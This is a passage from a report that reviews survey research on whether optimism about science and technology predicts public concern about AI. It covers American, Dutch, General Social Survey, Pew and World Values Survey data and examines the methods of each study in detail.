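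The public's answers suggest that support for regulating AI is a poor measure of worry about it, and so a poor substitute for a question about catastrophe. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and supported its use less, yet they were also less eager for regulation. People who lived in cities, earned more or did analytical work expected more personal benefit from AI and supported its use more, and they were also more likely to want it managed and regulated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that support for governing AI depends more on people's broader views about regulation, as reflected in their politics and individualism, than on how much good they expect AI to do.

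Even when a worried person supports regulation, we can't tell from that support what they are worried about. A truck driver may want rules for automated vehicles to protect his job. Someone else may think AI could kill everyone but oppose regulation because she expects the government to do it badly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, allows for this by treating perceived risk and trust as separate predictors of support for regulation. Support for careful management is an even worse measure of concern about catastrophe, because the public favoured it so strongly that it hardly distinguishes worried people from unworried ones.

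So even a large coefficient linking techno-skepticism with support for regulation would be little evidence of how people feel about extinction or loss of control. Optimism about AI itself, which ought to predict attitudes to AI better than optimism about technology does, was strongly related to one such attitude and only weakly to another in the same people. It therefore won't necessarily predict concern about catastrophe.

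### AI, nanotechnology and gene editing

If attitudes to AI come partly from a general outlook on science and technology, that outlook should also predict attitudes to other new fields. Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, tested this in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. They compared how well several aspects of people's worldviews predicted their attitudes to AI, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and human gene editing.

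Skepticism about AI and nanotechnology had similar predictors. People who described themselves as more spiritual were more skeptical about AI, nanotechnology and gene editing, as were people with a stronger aversion to tampering with nature. Religiosity consistently predicted skepticism only about gene editing. That fits the idea that gene editing raises particular religious questions, whereas people may see AI and nanotechnology more as products of modern science in general. The link between aversion to tampering with nature and skepticism about AI is perhaps surprising, since AI is software, and it too suggests that respondents were reacting to something broader than the details of each technology.

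Spiritual people were more skeptical about AI partly because they had less faith in science. Bastiaan Rutjens, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in *Why such distrust in science*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. He says that spirituality, moral concerns and general trust in science usually matter more than political ideology and religiosity in skepticism about nanotechnology and AI. Trust in science is close to general technology optimism but not identical to it, since a person can trust scientists' findings and dislike what companies build with them.

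The results may not apply everywhere. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), where Rutjens works, the distinction between religious and spiritual belief may be particularly relevant in highly secular countries such as the Netherlands. In the American survey, by contrast, conservatives were less supportive of AI, so politics played some part there.

The Dutch and American studies tested different things, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether AI is just another new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stress that AI is different, because egalitarianism and risk aversion usually go with skepticism about emerging technologies, but in their survey both went with support for AI. Većkalov and colleagues found the same worldview predictors for AI as for nanotechnology. Social values such as egalitarianism may relate differently to support for AI than to support for nuclear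 power or genetically modified crops, while attitudes to science and technology as a whole predict views of AI much as one would expect.

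## Two American surveys of 2024 on faith in science and worry about AI

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues linked people's outlook on technology to their support for AI, but didn't ask how worried they were about it. Two American surveys did in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports on one of them. The other is the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972.

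### Eight worries, one of them near loss of control

In May 2024, Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults from an online panel. The sample matched census figures for age, gender, education, region and race, but it wasn't a probability sample.

Respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI and later rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of its development, from 1 ("not at all concerned") to 7 ("extremely concerned"). The figures below come from the paper's appendix.

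| Possible outcome | Average concern | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 57% |
| AI-generated calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information | 5.26 | 54% |
| AI threatens a job that you trained for and enjoy | 4.56 | 39% |
| Kindergarten children prefer robot kittens to human company | 4.47 | 38% |
| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 | 37% |
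| Facial recognition and crime prediction lead to over-policing | 4.29 | 34% |
| A robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 33% |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 | 30% |

None of the eight items mentions extinction. Most are everyday AI harms, and some people would welcome the last one. Only the item about sentient robots comes near loss of control, since a conscious robot might have aims of its own. But a system could escape human control without being conscious, and a conscious robot might still be obedient. Someone might also worry about sentient robots because people would mistreat them.

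The omission is a pity, because Palm and colleagues were aware of the subject. Their introduction quotes a warning from AI researchers about "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

For their main analysis, they combined the eight ratings into one concern score. The ratings were consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would mean the items were perfectly correlated. For eight items, that implies a typical correlation of about 0.46 between any two. People who worried a lot about scams therefore tended to worry about sentient robots too, though with many exceptions.

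### One general question and two about AI

Palm and colleagues tested three attitudes as predictors, measuring each with one question. For the first, which they called "trust in science", respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale between the view that "science enables us to overcome almost any problem" and the view that it has unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones.

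This is the only one of the three that measures general technology optimism, though imperfectly. It concerns science more than technology, and its two ends are not real opposites. A doctor may believe both that medicine can beat almost any disease and that each new drug brings new side effects, which leaves her no clear place on the scale. The pessimistic end also resembles a common worry about AI. Because respondents had read the definition of AI at the start of the survey, some may have been thinking of AI and given much the same answer to both questions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about technology before they mentioned AI.

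The coding of the scale is also unclear. As printed, it runs from 1, meaning that science definitely overcomes problems, to 7, meaning that it definitely creates new ones, but Palm and colleagues interpret high scores as high trust. They probably reversed the scale before running the regressions, although the paper doesn't mention it. Otherwise, the results would mean that people who think science creates new problems are less worried about AI, more supportive of it and more hopeful about its effects, which would contradict the Spanish, Dutch and earlier American surveys. The rest of this section assumes that they reversed it.

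The second attitude was support for innovation. Respondents rated the statement that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate "while thinking and planning intelligently for any collateral effects of AI". Palm and colleagues call this optimism toward innovation, but the statement is an opinion about how to govern AI in particular. It also combines freedom with planning, so enthusiastic and cautious people could agree with it for different reasons.

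For the third, precaution, respondents said whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This question is also about AI, and it is hardly separate from the outcome, since someone who is very concerned about what AI will do has reason to want scientists to understand it first.

### What predicted concern and what predicted support

Palm and colleagues put all three attitudes into one regression, along with use of AI tools, gender, race, education, income, party and religiosity. They also ran the same regression for support for developing AI, again on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the main coefficients:

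| Predictor | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in science, per point | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| Freedom for Silicon Valley, per point | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| Precaution, per point | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Use of an AI tool | −0.26 | 0.86 |
| Female | 0.27 | −0.36 |
| Religiosity, per point | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Republican | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Democrat | −0.01 | 0.05 |

People who trusted science more were less concerned about AI than otherwise similar people. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.03, so it is very unlikely to result from sampling error alone. Party identification was not a significant predictor of either outcome. The standard errors for the two parties are about 0.09 in the first column, so the data are compatible with a party difference of up to about 0.2 points in concern, but not with a large one.

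Several variables predicted support for AI much better than they predicted concern. Users of AI tools were 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI than non-users but only 0.26 points less concerned about it. Precaution showed the reverse pattern, with people who wanted scientists to understand the problems first being more concerned but hardly less supportive. A researcher who used support for AI to measure low concern would therefore overstate the importance of using AI and miss most of the importance of precaution.

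The coefficients for trust in science were steadier, at 0.22 for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 0.23 for whether its effects will be positive. The coefficient for concern was a little smaller, but the concern score also varies less from person to person than a single rating does. Its standard deviation, inferred from the appendix and the reliability figure, is about 1.4, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 for the individual worries. Given this narrower spread, trust in science may predict concern about as well as it predicts support.

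The regression could understate the importance of trust in science because it holds constant people's opinions about freedom for Silicon Valley and precaution with AI. If faith in science is part of why someone wants AI companies left alone, holding that opinion constant removes some of the link the study is meant to measure. Trust in science might have a larger coefficient in a regression without the two AI opinions.

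Other omissions could have the opposite effect. The researchers set out to test whether age mattered, but their regression table has no row for it. They also did not measure general anxiety, which may make people both doubt science and fear AI.

### How much is 0.17 of a point?

The scale for trust in science has seven answers and so six steps. Moving from the most pessimistic answer to the most optimistic one gives:

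6 × (−0.17) = −1.02

The most optimistic respondents would thus score about one point lower on concern than the most pessimistic, other things being equal. Average concern across the eight items is about 4.6. If the average respondent sits in the middle of the trust scale, the strongest optimists would average about 4.1 and the strongest pessimists about 5.1. On the printed scale, 4 means "moderately concerned" and 5 means "concerned", so even people with nearly unlimited faith in science would, on average, be moderately worried about these outcomes.

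This one-point difference can't fairly be compared with the gender gap of 0.27 to conclude that faith in science matters almost four times as much as gender. The gender gap compares two groups that each make up about half of the population, whereas the one-point difference compares people at the two ends of a seven-point scale, where there may be few respondents, and leaves out everyone in between.

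A fairer comparison would use equally common differences. A variable that splits a sample in half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap between women and men covers two standard deviations. Palm and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of the trust question, but suppose it is 1.5. Two standard deviations would then be three points, and the matching difference in concern would be 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. Faith in science would still come out ahead of gender, though by a factor of about two. (On the same assumption, the standardised coefficient is roughly −0.18.)

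The coefficient for using an AI tool is harder to interpret. The question had five answers, from "never" to "daily". If the regression used all five, daily users would be 4 × 0.86 = 3.4 points more supportive of AI than people who never use it, out of a possible six, which is hard to believe. The standard error is also as large as the one for gender, as expected for a yes-or-no variable. So Palm and colleagues probably compared users with non-users, although they don't say so. If they did, the trust question's full range of one point should not be compared with the 0.26 for AI use either.

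Together, the predictors explain roughly 18% of the variation in concern, which is ordinary for an attitude survey, and trust in science explains only part of that. The 18% is an estimate from other published figures, because the paper doesn't report the share of variance explained. The concern score has a variance of about 2.0, and the regression's fit statistics imply that about 1.65 of this remains unexplained.

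Palm and colleagues report the distribution of answers to each of the eight questions but no separate regressions, so their results don't show whether people who trust science worry less about sentient robots in particular. The coefficient for the combined score is, in effect, the average of the coefficients for the eight questions. If trust in science had no link with concern about sentient robots, the other seven coefficients would need to average only −0.19 for the overall figure to remain −0.17. A complete absence of a link is unlikely, given how closely the eight worries go together, but the published result is compatible with it. The result is even more indirect evidence about extinction, which respondents were not asked about.

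### Technology and AI in the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey is better able to reach people who dislike technology. It uses a probability sample, and its *What's New in 2024* reports that the organisers randomly chose whether to offer each person a web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. The 2024 edition also included, for the first time, a set of questions on digital societies from an international survey programme.

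Three of these questions measure general technology optimism. Their definition of technology includes machinery, equipment, digital devices and software, and they don't mention AI. The table gives the unweighted answers from the General Social Survey's *techesy*, *nextgen1* and *harmgood1* pages and excludes people who didn't choose a position. Roughly 1,570 people rated each statement.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
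|---|---|---|---|
| Technology makes our lives easier | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Technology provides more opportunities for the next generation | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| Overall, technology does more harm than good | 24% | 35% | 41% |

The share of Americans who count as optimists depends heavily on which statement is used. Four in five thought technology makes life easier, but only two in five rejected the idea that it does more harm than good. Part of the gap may come from people agreeing out of habit, since only the third statement is worded against technology. But the statements also differ in substance. A father who banks by phone and thinks social media has made his daughter miserable could sincerely agree with both the first and the third. The third is closest to this report's definition of general technology optimism, because respondents have to judge technology as a whole.

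The same people also answered three questions about AI. The General Social Survey's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists one on worry about AI, one on driverless cars and one on medicine, but none that appears to be about extinction or loss of control. The worry question is about jobs, so researchers can use the survey to test whether technology optimists are less worried about an everyday AI harm. The survey has a better sample and better measures of optimism than Palm and colleagues had.

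It also asks about confidence in the scientific community, which would allow a comparison with their trust question. But only one of the survey's three questionnaire versions contains both the confidence question and the AI questions, so the sample for that comparison would be much smaller.

### A first analysis of worry about jobs

One published analysis of these data, Banerjee's *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2026), examined who worries that machines, computer programs and AI will take over many human jobs within ten years. Its author is at a high school and it appeared in the National High School Journal of Science, so it is better treated as a lead to follow up than as an established finding. Its figures are still useful because the script is public and the main mistakes are easy to identify.

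Overall, 69% of the respondents were very or somewhat worried about jobs. Worry was less common among those who strongly agreed that technology makes our lives easier, at 59%, against 73% of those who merely agreed and 76% of those who took neither side. Banerjee describes the statement as being that technology provides more opportunities, but the supplementary materials show that the analysis used the question about making life easier.

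The raw odds of worry were about 1.9 times as high among people who agreed as among those who strongly agreed. After Banerjee adjusted for demographics and other attitudes, including comfort with driverless cars and with robot surgery, the odds ratio was 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.52). General optimism therefore predicted worry about jobs even among people equally comfortable with these two uses of AI, although the interval is wide enough that the link could be very weak.

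This compares enthusiastic optimists with milder ones, who together made up 85% of the sample. Only 35 people disagreed that technology makes life easier. Of these, 87% were worried, but the group is too small to establish how worried outright pessimists are. A clear majority of even the most enthusiastic group worried about jobs, so strong optimism about technology does not rule out worry about AI.

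The statement about harm and good should be the better test, but Banerjee's script reverses its labels, marking 1 as "strongly disagree" when in the General Social Survey it means "strongly agree". (The script makes the same mistake with the question on whether men or women benefit more from digital technology; the survey's *gendtech* page gives the correct order.) With the labels corrected, people who rejected the idea that technology does more harm than good were less worried about jobs, but the trend in the main regression was far from significant (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.39 to 1.75).

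That regression combines "somewhat worried" and "very worried" into one answer. When Banerjee ran a separate regression for each level of worry, the coefficient for this trend was −0.19 for being at least somewhat worried and −1.46 for being very worried. Rejecting the statement about harm may therefore be linked more to not being very worried than to not being worried at all. The supplementary materials give no standard errors for these two coefficients, so this evidence is only suggestive, but a reanalysis should keep the two answers separate.

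Banerjee also left out 462 of the 1,536 people who answered the question about jobs, because they had not answered another question or never used the internet. Non-users of the internet are a small group, but excluding them matters in a study of attitudes to technology. The regression also has no measure of income or politics.

Two other results concern predictors that researchers often use in place of general optimism. People who were more comfortable with being driven in a driverless car were less worried about jobs, with an odds ratio of 0.92 for each point on a scale from 0 to 10. But the question introduces the driving as something done by "robots or Artificial Intelligence", according to the General Social Survey's *aidrive* page, so it has the same limitation as Palm and colleagues' questions on innovation and precaution. Frequent internet users were more worried, with an odds ratio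 of 1.26 for each step on a six-step scale, but people who used AI tools were less concerned in Palm and colleagues' survey. Familiarity was therefore an inconsistent predictor, as it was in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

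## International surveys on whether AI is good for society, 2019 to 2025

American, Spanish and Dutch surveys can't show whether people elsewhere who are optimistic about technology are also optimistic about AI. Two analyses cover much more of the world, one with 20 economies and the other with 24 country samples. Both measure general attitudes to science and overall evaluations of AI, but neither measures views on AI catastrophe.

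### Science and AI in 20 economies

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, including Brazil, India, Sweden and Taiwan. Interviews ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Pew defined AI as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors" and asked respondents to consider the advantages and disadvantages of developing it, then say whether it had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society.

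Rice and Wu group two of the survey's questions together as support for science. One asked whether developments in science had had a mostly positive, mostly negative, or equally positive and negative effect on society. This is close to a question about general technology optimism, but it asks only about science. The other asked whether government investment in research is usually worthwhile. That is partly a question about public spending, and 88% said yes, so it does little to separate optimists from other respondents.

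The first question separates optimists from lukewarm people better, because lukewarm people can choose the middle answer. Langer Research points out that in 10 of the 20 places surveyed, half or fewer of respondents called the effect of science mostly positive. The United States was one of them, at 41%. On the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, by contrast, the great majority of Americans score as optimists.

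Overall, 65.0% said AI had been good for society, from 43.4% in France to 84.5% in India. These figures exclude the 14.2% who volunteered "both" or "neither", didn't know or refused to answer. They may also be a few points off. Rice and Wu's figure for the United States is 56.3%, but Pew Research Center's results, 47% good and 44% bad, give 52% when other answers are excluded. The difference probably comes from weighting, since Pew adjusts its results to match the population and Rice and Wu's table seems to contain raw counts. An error of that size would hardly affect the 41-point spread between countries.

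Rice and Wu then used regressions to compare the predictors, holding constant the other predictors and the economy people lived in. The last column below shows each coefficient from their linear model multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation. This is how much the share calling AI good differs, on average, with a typical difference in the predictor.

| Predictor | Odds ratio, per unit | Percentage points, per standard deviation |
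|---|---|---|
| Effect of science on society (three answers) | 1.72 | 6.8 |
| Trust in institutions (four-point scale) | 1.66 | 6.2 |
| Education | 1.15 | 4.3 |
| Sex (men against women) | 1.53 | 4.2 |
| Religiousness | 0.84 | −3.2 |
| Government investment in science worthwhile | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| Rating of the media's science coverage | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| How often people meet science in the news | 1.09 | 1.5 |

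People's view of science predicted support for AI most strongly, with trust in institutions close behind. Before standardization, people who called the effect of science mostly positive were about 11 percentage points more likely to favour AI than similar people who chose the middle answer, and about 22 points more likely than those who called it mostly negative.

These two predictors also overlap. The trust score averages people's trust in the government, the military, the news media, business leaders and scientists. Someone who thinks science has done a lot of good probably trusts scientists too, so holding trust constant may remove part of the link between views of science and opinions of AI. Rice and Wu report that, of the five kinds of trust, trust in business leaders had the strongest influence on opinions of AI and trust in the military had none.

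Rice and Wu couldn't measure awareness well, which may be why it looks unimportant in the table. They theorize that awareness, knowledge and trust make people less uncertain about a new technology. For awareness, they used Pew's data on how often people saw science in the news, but a person can follow news about space and medicine for years without learning much about AI.

The figure for education is also doubtful. Rice and Wu say they standardised education within each economy, which should give it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but their table reports an average of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 1.52. The variable was probably miscoded, and if the true standard deviation is 1, the figure could be closer to 3 points than 4.

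All these links explain little of the variation in people's opinions. The logistic model classified 70.2% of people correctly, but guessing "good" for everyone would have been right about 66% of the time. In India, both methods were right 83% of the time. The regressions also covered only 22,397 of the 32,330 respondents, because they excluded anyone who skipped a question. People with no firm views about science, institutions or AI are presumably overrepresented among those excluded.

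Still, when Rice and Wu ran a separate regression for each of the 20 economies, people with a better opinion of science were more favourable to AI in every one, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Italy. Italy's odds ratio of 1.98 is above average and its sample is no smaller than several others, so Rice and Wu may have left out the asterisk that marks significance. Trust was significant in 17 economies and sex in 13.

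The strength of the link varied by country. The odds ratio for each step on the science question was 2.46 in Sweden, 2.27 in Canada and 2.14 in the United States, but only 1.21 in Malaysia, 1.36 in Brazil and 1.45 in India. High approval of AI alone doesn't explain the weak links. Nearly everyone in India approved, which left little disagreement to predict, but the link was even weaker in Malaysia, where only 54% said AI was good, and stronger in Singapore (1.89), where 83% did.

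Support for science doesn't always extend to particular technologies. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2020) found that large majorities saw benefits from public investment in research but were ambivalent about some scientific developments. In most of the 20 places, views on the safety of genetically modified food were far more negative than positive. Americans also viewed the use of robots to automate jobs less favorably than AI, with 41% calling such automation good and 50% calling it bad.

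### Two questions in the World Values Survey

Flanders and Nungsari's preprint, dated 27 October 2026, uses much newer data, from the April 2026 release of the World Values Survey's eighth round. The release is provisional because the round, which began in January 2024, is planned to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. It covers 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. Interviews began in 2024 in 16 of the countries and in 2025 in the other eight, after people had had at least a year to try ChatGPT.

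The science question, repeated from earlier rounds, is whether science and technology have made the world better or worse off. In the Greek version of the World Values Survey's *WVS 2025 Questionnaire* (2025), the AI question is whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Interviewers can record that a person has never heard of AI, but they don't read that option aloud. There is no middle answer, so a woman who expects AI to cure diseases and ruin her profession has to choose one side or say she doesn't know.

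The science question comes first, so the AI question can't influence its answer, but the science answer could influence the AI answer. Only two questions, both about climate change, separate them, and someone who has just rated science and technology 9 out of 10 may feel some pressure to be consistent. By 2024, AI may also have been the first technology that came to mind when an interviewer mentioned technology. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the link between the two answers is not circular, because one is about science and technology as a whole and the other is about AI specifically. That is fair, but the two judgements probably overlap more than they would have a decade earlier. Rice and Wu's result is useful here because it predates ChatGPT and the question mentioned only science.

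### How much the science question adds to a prediction

To find out what goes with a favourable view of AI, Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 287 survey questions to predict who called AI good. They used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each designed to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might first separate people who rated science above 7 from the rest, then split each group by whether they use email. The researchers tested the model on a fifth of the respondents, whom they had left out of the training data.

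They measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who called AI good than to a randomly chosen person who called it bad. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Guessing "good" for everyone can raise the percentage of correct guesses, but not the AUC.

The full model had an AUC of .769, so it ordered about 77 of every 100 such pairs correctly. When Flanders and Nungsari removed the science question and retrained the model, the AUC fell to .747, or about 75 pairs. When they also removed the other questions about science and technology, it fell only slightly further, to .746.

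The science question was the strongest predictor in the survey, but the drop of two pairs in 100 measures only what it adds to 286 other questions, many of which are related to it. A model can already predict a person's view of science reasonably well from their education, age, religious beliefs and whether they want experts to make decisions. The small drop is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link between the two answers. A separate analysis divided each prediction among the answers behind it, and the science question had by far the widest range of contributions.

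Flanders and Nungsari also trained ten models for each country, each on a different random split of the sample. The science question was among the top ten predictors in at least one model in all 24 countries. This is a lenient standard, since a question ranked at random would meet it in roughly 30% of countries. More convincingly, in 20 countries the question ranked in the top ten in at least half of the models. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, did so in five.

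The science question's high rank in all 24 countries doesn't establish that optimists about science were more favourable to AI in every one. The rank reflects only how well the question predicts views of AI, and the question would predict them just as well in a country where people who admired science were more hostile to AI.

### Where the link is strong and where it is weak

Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values and circumstances, without using the answers about AI. Within each group, they used regression to estimate the direction and size of the relationship between science optimism and calling AI good, holding constant the country and ten other measures, such as resources, religious outlook and trust in institutions. They expressed each result as the percentage-point difference in calling AI good associated with each standard deviation of science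 optimism among people in the same country.

In nine of the 11 groups, people with more faith in science were reliably more favourable to AI. The adjusted difference ranged from 4.7 points among religious traditionalists who belong to many associations to 16.6 points among secular, socially liberal people who are open to outsiders. In the latter group, a third of whom were Canadian, 54% called AI good overall, so one might expect about 70% among those one standard deviation above average in science optimism.

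The estimates for the other two groups were smaller and too imprecise to be reliable. One was a small group hostile to outsiders. The other, the largest of the 11 at 18% of the sample, consisted of religious people with restrictive views on personal morality, fewer resources and a preference for redistribution. This group was not especially hostile to AI, and 60% of its members with an opinion called AI good.

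The groups hardly differed in their average opinion of AI, with favourable shares between 49.1% and 62.2%. Group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in opinions, so people with similar values and circumstances disagreed about AI nearly as much as the public at large did. Science optimism was one of the few measures that often distinguished people in the same group who held different opinions of AI.

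The researchers also sorted the countries into three sets, shown in the table, based on each country's mix of these groups and its average values. The third column counts only people who called AI good or bad, as Flanders and Nungsari do. The last column is a rough calculation that adds people who had never heard of AI to the total.

| Countries | Science optimism and calling AI good, per standard deviation | Call AI good, of those with a verdict | Call AI good, counting those who had not heard of it |
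|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | Negative but imprecise | 65.7% | About 54% |
| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 8.0 points | 57.3% | About 50% |
| Secular: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 14.3 points | 61.0% | About 57% |

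In the secular countries, the 14.3 points correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.1 per standard deviation. Rice and Wu's results imply about 1.7 in Sweden, their strongest case, and 1.6 in the United States. These figures can't establish a trend, because the ten-point scale captures finer differences than three answers can and the World Values Survey question includes technology. The link may still have strengthened after ChatGPT, as AI became a more familiar example of technology.

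The two studies do agree that the link is stronger in more secular places. Of the seven places that appear in both, six are in the secular set (Canada, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, Taiwan and the United States), and their odds ratios in Rice and Wu's analysis range from 1.67 to 2.46. The seventh, Malaysia, is in the mixed set and had the weakest link of Rice and Wu's 20 economies. Most of the earlier evidence that a general outlook on science predicts views of AI came from the United States and Western Europe, including Većkalov and colleagues' samples from the highly secular Netherlands. Applying those results worldwide would probably overstate the strength of the link.

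In the religious-traditional countries, a standard deviation more science optimism went with roughly 4 points less approval of AI, but this estimate comes from only four countries and the uncertainty around it easily includes zero. It supports a weaker link than in the secular countries more strongly than it supports a negative link. The difference between the sets of countries persisted when Flanders and Nungsari used only the 16 samples that started in 2024, and when they used only questions with enough answers in every country.

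Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on 23 countries, had it predict the answers in the one left out, and repeated this for every country. The average AUC was .654. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below .55, barely better than chance, so the patterns found in other countries were of little help in distinguishing supporters of AI from critics there.

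### Why comparing countries gives a different answer

Of the three sets of countries, the religious-traditional set had the lowest average optimism about science but the highest share of people calling AI good. Someone comparing the three sets' averages might conclude that optimism about science makes people wary of AI.

A pattern among countries can differ from the pattern among the people in them. In a hypothetical country A, 80% of people are optimistic about science. Of these optimists, 70% say AI is good, compared with 40% of everyone else, so the national figure is 64%. In country B, only 40% of people are optimists, but 80% of them and 60% of everyone else say AI is good, so the national figure is 68%. Optimists are more favourable than other people in both countries, but the country with fewer optimists is more favourable overall. Something other than optimism, such as rapid economic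 growth or enthusiastic news coverage, raises approval among both groups in B.

In the four real countries, unlike in this example, the positive link among individuals has not been established. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people without much faith in science might still welcome AI because they associate it with economic catch-up, national strength or orderly administration. People who think officials are corrupt might also prefer a machine. The World Values Survey has no questions that could test these ideas.

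Part of the reversal may come from who gave an opinion. In the religious-traditional countries, 17.5% of the people counted in this comparison had never heard of AI, against 5.8% in the secular ones. Those who had heard of it are a more selected group, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt, as Flanders and Nungsari themselves note. If people who had not heard of AI are included in the total, the share calling it good is about 54% in the religious-traditional countries and 57% in the secular ones, and the reversal disappears. (Multiplying group averages gives only approximate figures, and Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody as not having heard of AI, probably because of how interviewers there used the questionnaire.)

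Both ways of counting are valid. People who have never heard of AI aren't against it, so it would be odd to treat them as critics. But we can't assume that their opinions would divide in the same way as those of people who have heard of it. In a poorer country, people who know about AI are more likely to be educated, live in cities and have good internet connections, and such people may view AI more favourably than most.

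Awareness of AI still varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, found a strong correlation between national income and how much people had heard about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. India was the most favourable of Rice and Wu's 20 economies five years earlier, so much of that enthusiasm must have come from people who knew little about AI.

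In 2025, instead of using the good-or-bad question, Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half of respondents in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. In the median country, 42% were equally concerned and excited. Forcing people to choose between good and bad hides this ambivalence, and small differences in wording or translation could change which answer many of them choose.

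South Koreans were also among the most favourable in 2019 and 2020, while Americans and Australians were lukewarm then too. Italians were on the favourable side in the earlier survey, with 70% calling AI good, but were among the most worried in 2025. They may have changed their minds after ChatGPT was released, or they may have thought both times that AI did more good than harm but was spreading uncomfortably fast.

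National averages are a poor guide to individuals' opinions. In Rice and Wu's data, the country or territory people lived in accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in opinions of AI. The French and Indian averages are 41 points apart, but more than two in five French respondents with an opinion called AI good, and about one in seven Indians called it bad.

### How much weight the preprint can bear

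Flanders and Nungsari's analysis has not been peer reviewed, and they describe it as exploratory because they developed the method while studying the data. With 287 questions and many ways to group people, this approach can produce impressive patterns that are partly due to chance. Changing technical settings also moved many people from one group to another. The finding on science optimism held up best. Science optimism was the only measure whose link with views of AI differed between groups in each of three alternative groupings.

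The researchers also relied heavily on AI, using OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT to help devise methods, write the analysis code and draft the manuscript. At an earlier stage, another model, GLM-5.2, summarised groups and suggested interpretations. Flanders and Nungsari say they reviewed the AI's work and that saved scripts computed all the reported numbers from the survey data. They have published the code, so anyone with access to the same release of the survey can check the results. Such checks matter more than usual here, because any remaining coding error would be hard to spot from the paper alone.

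The results on who called AI good leave out 7,157 people, or 17% of the sample, who had not heard of AI, didn't know, gave no answer or were not asked. The adjusted differences therefore describe people with a definite opinion. They could be larger or smaller in the whole population, depending on what the others would think if they learned more. The 24 countries also don't represent the world, since China, India, Brazil, Russia and most of Western Europe are missing.

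### What "bad for humanity" can mean

In the World Values Survey, 43% of the people who gave a verdict said AI was bad for humanity. The interviewers didn't ask for reasons, and people could have given that answer without fearing a catastrophe, for example because they thought AI would destroy worthwhile jobs or that chatbots were making children lonely.

Other surveys suggest that people have many reasons besides catastrophe to worry about AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 people, who rated statements about what AI would do within ten years. A positive score means that people on average expected the outcome. Misuse by criminals scored 68, supervision of people's private lives 56, and the destruction of humanity −20. Respondents also rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than the other two outcomes, although they strongly disliked the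 idea.

However, the statement that people will no longer be able to control AI scored 18, so respondents on average expected it. Losing control could mean anything from a company being unable to stop its chatbot insulting customers to machines permanently taking charge, and only the latter is a catastrophic risk. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who dismiss extinction also dismiss every other catastrophic scenario.

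YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* asked people to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. These figures don't measure how many people fear extinction from AI, because someone can think AI quite dangerous and still rank it fourth. But they make it unlikely that most people who call AI bad for humanity are thinking of extinction.

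People who call AI good can still fear a catastrophe, as could those who answered "on balance good" in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Pew's question is even less suited to measuring such fears, because Pew asked whether AI had mostly been good or bad so far. A respondent could approve of everything AI had done by 2020 and still fear what it would do by 2040.

The link between optimism about science and a favorable view of AI could therefore come entirely from opinions about everyday harms and benefits. Suppose 35% of science optimists and 50% of other people call AI bad, and 5% of each group do so because they fear extinction. The optimists would be 15 points less likely to call AI bad but just as likely to fear that it will kill everyone.

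## Surveys on fear of an AI takeover

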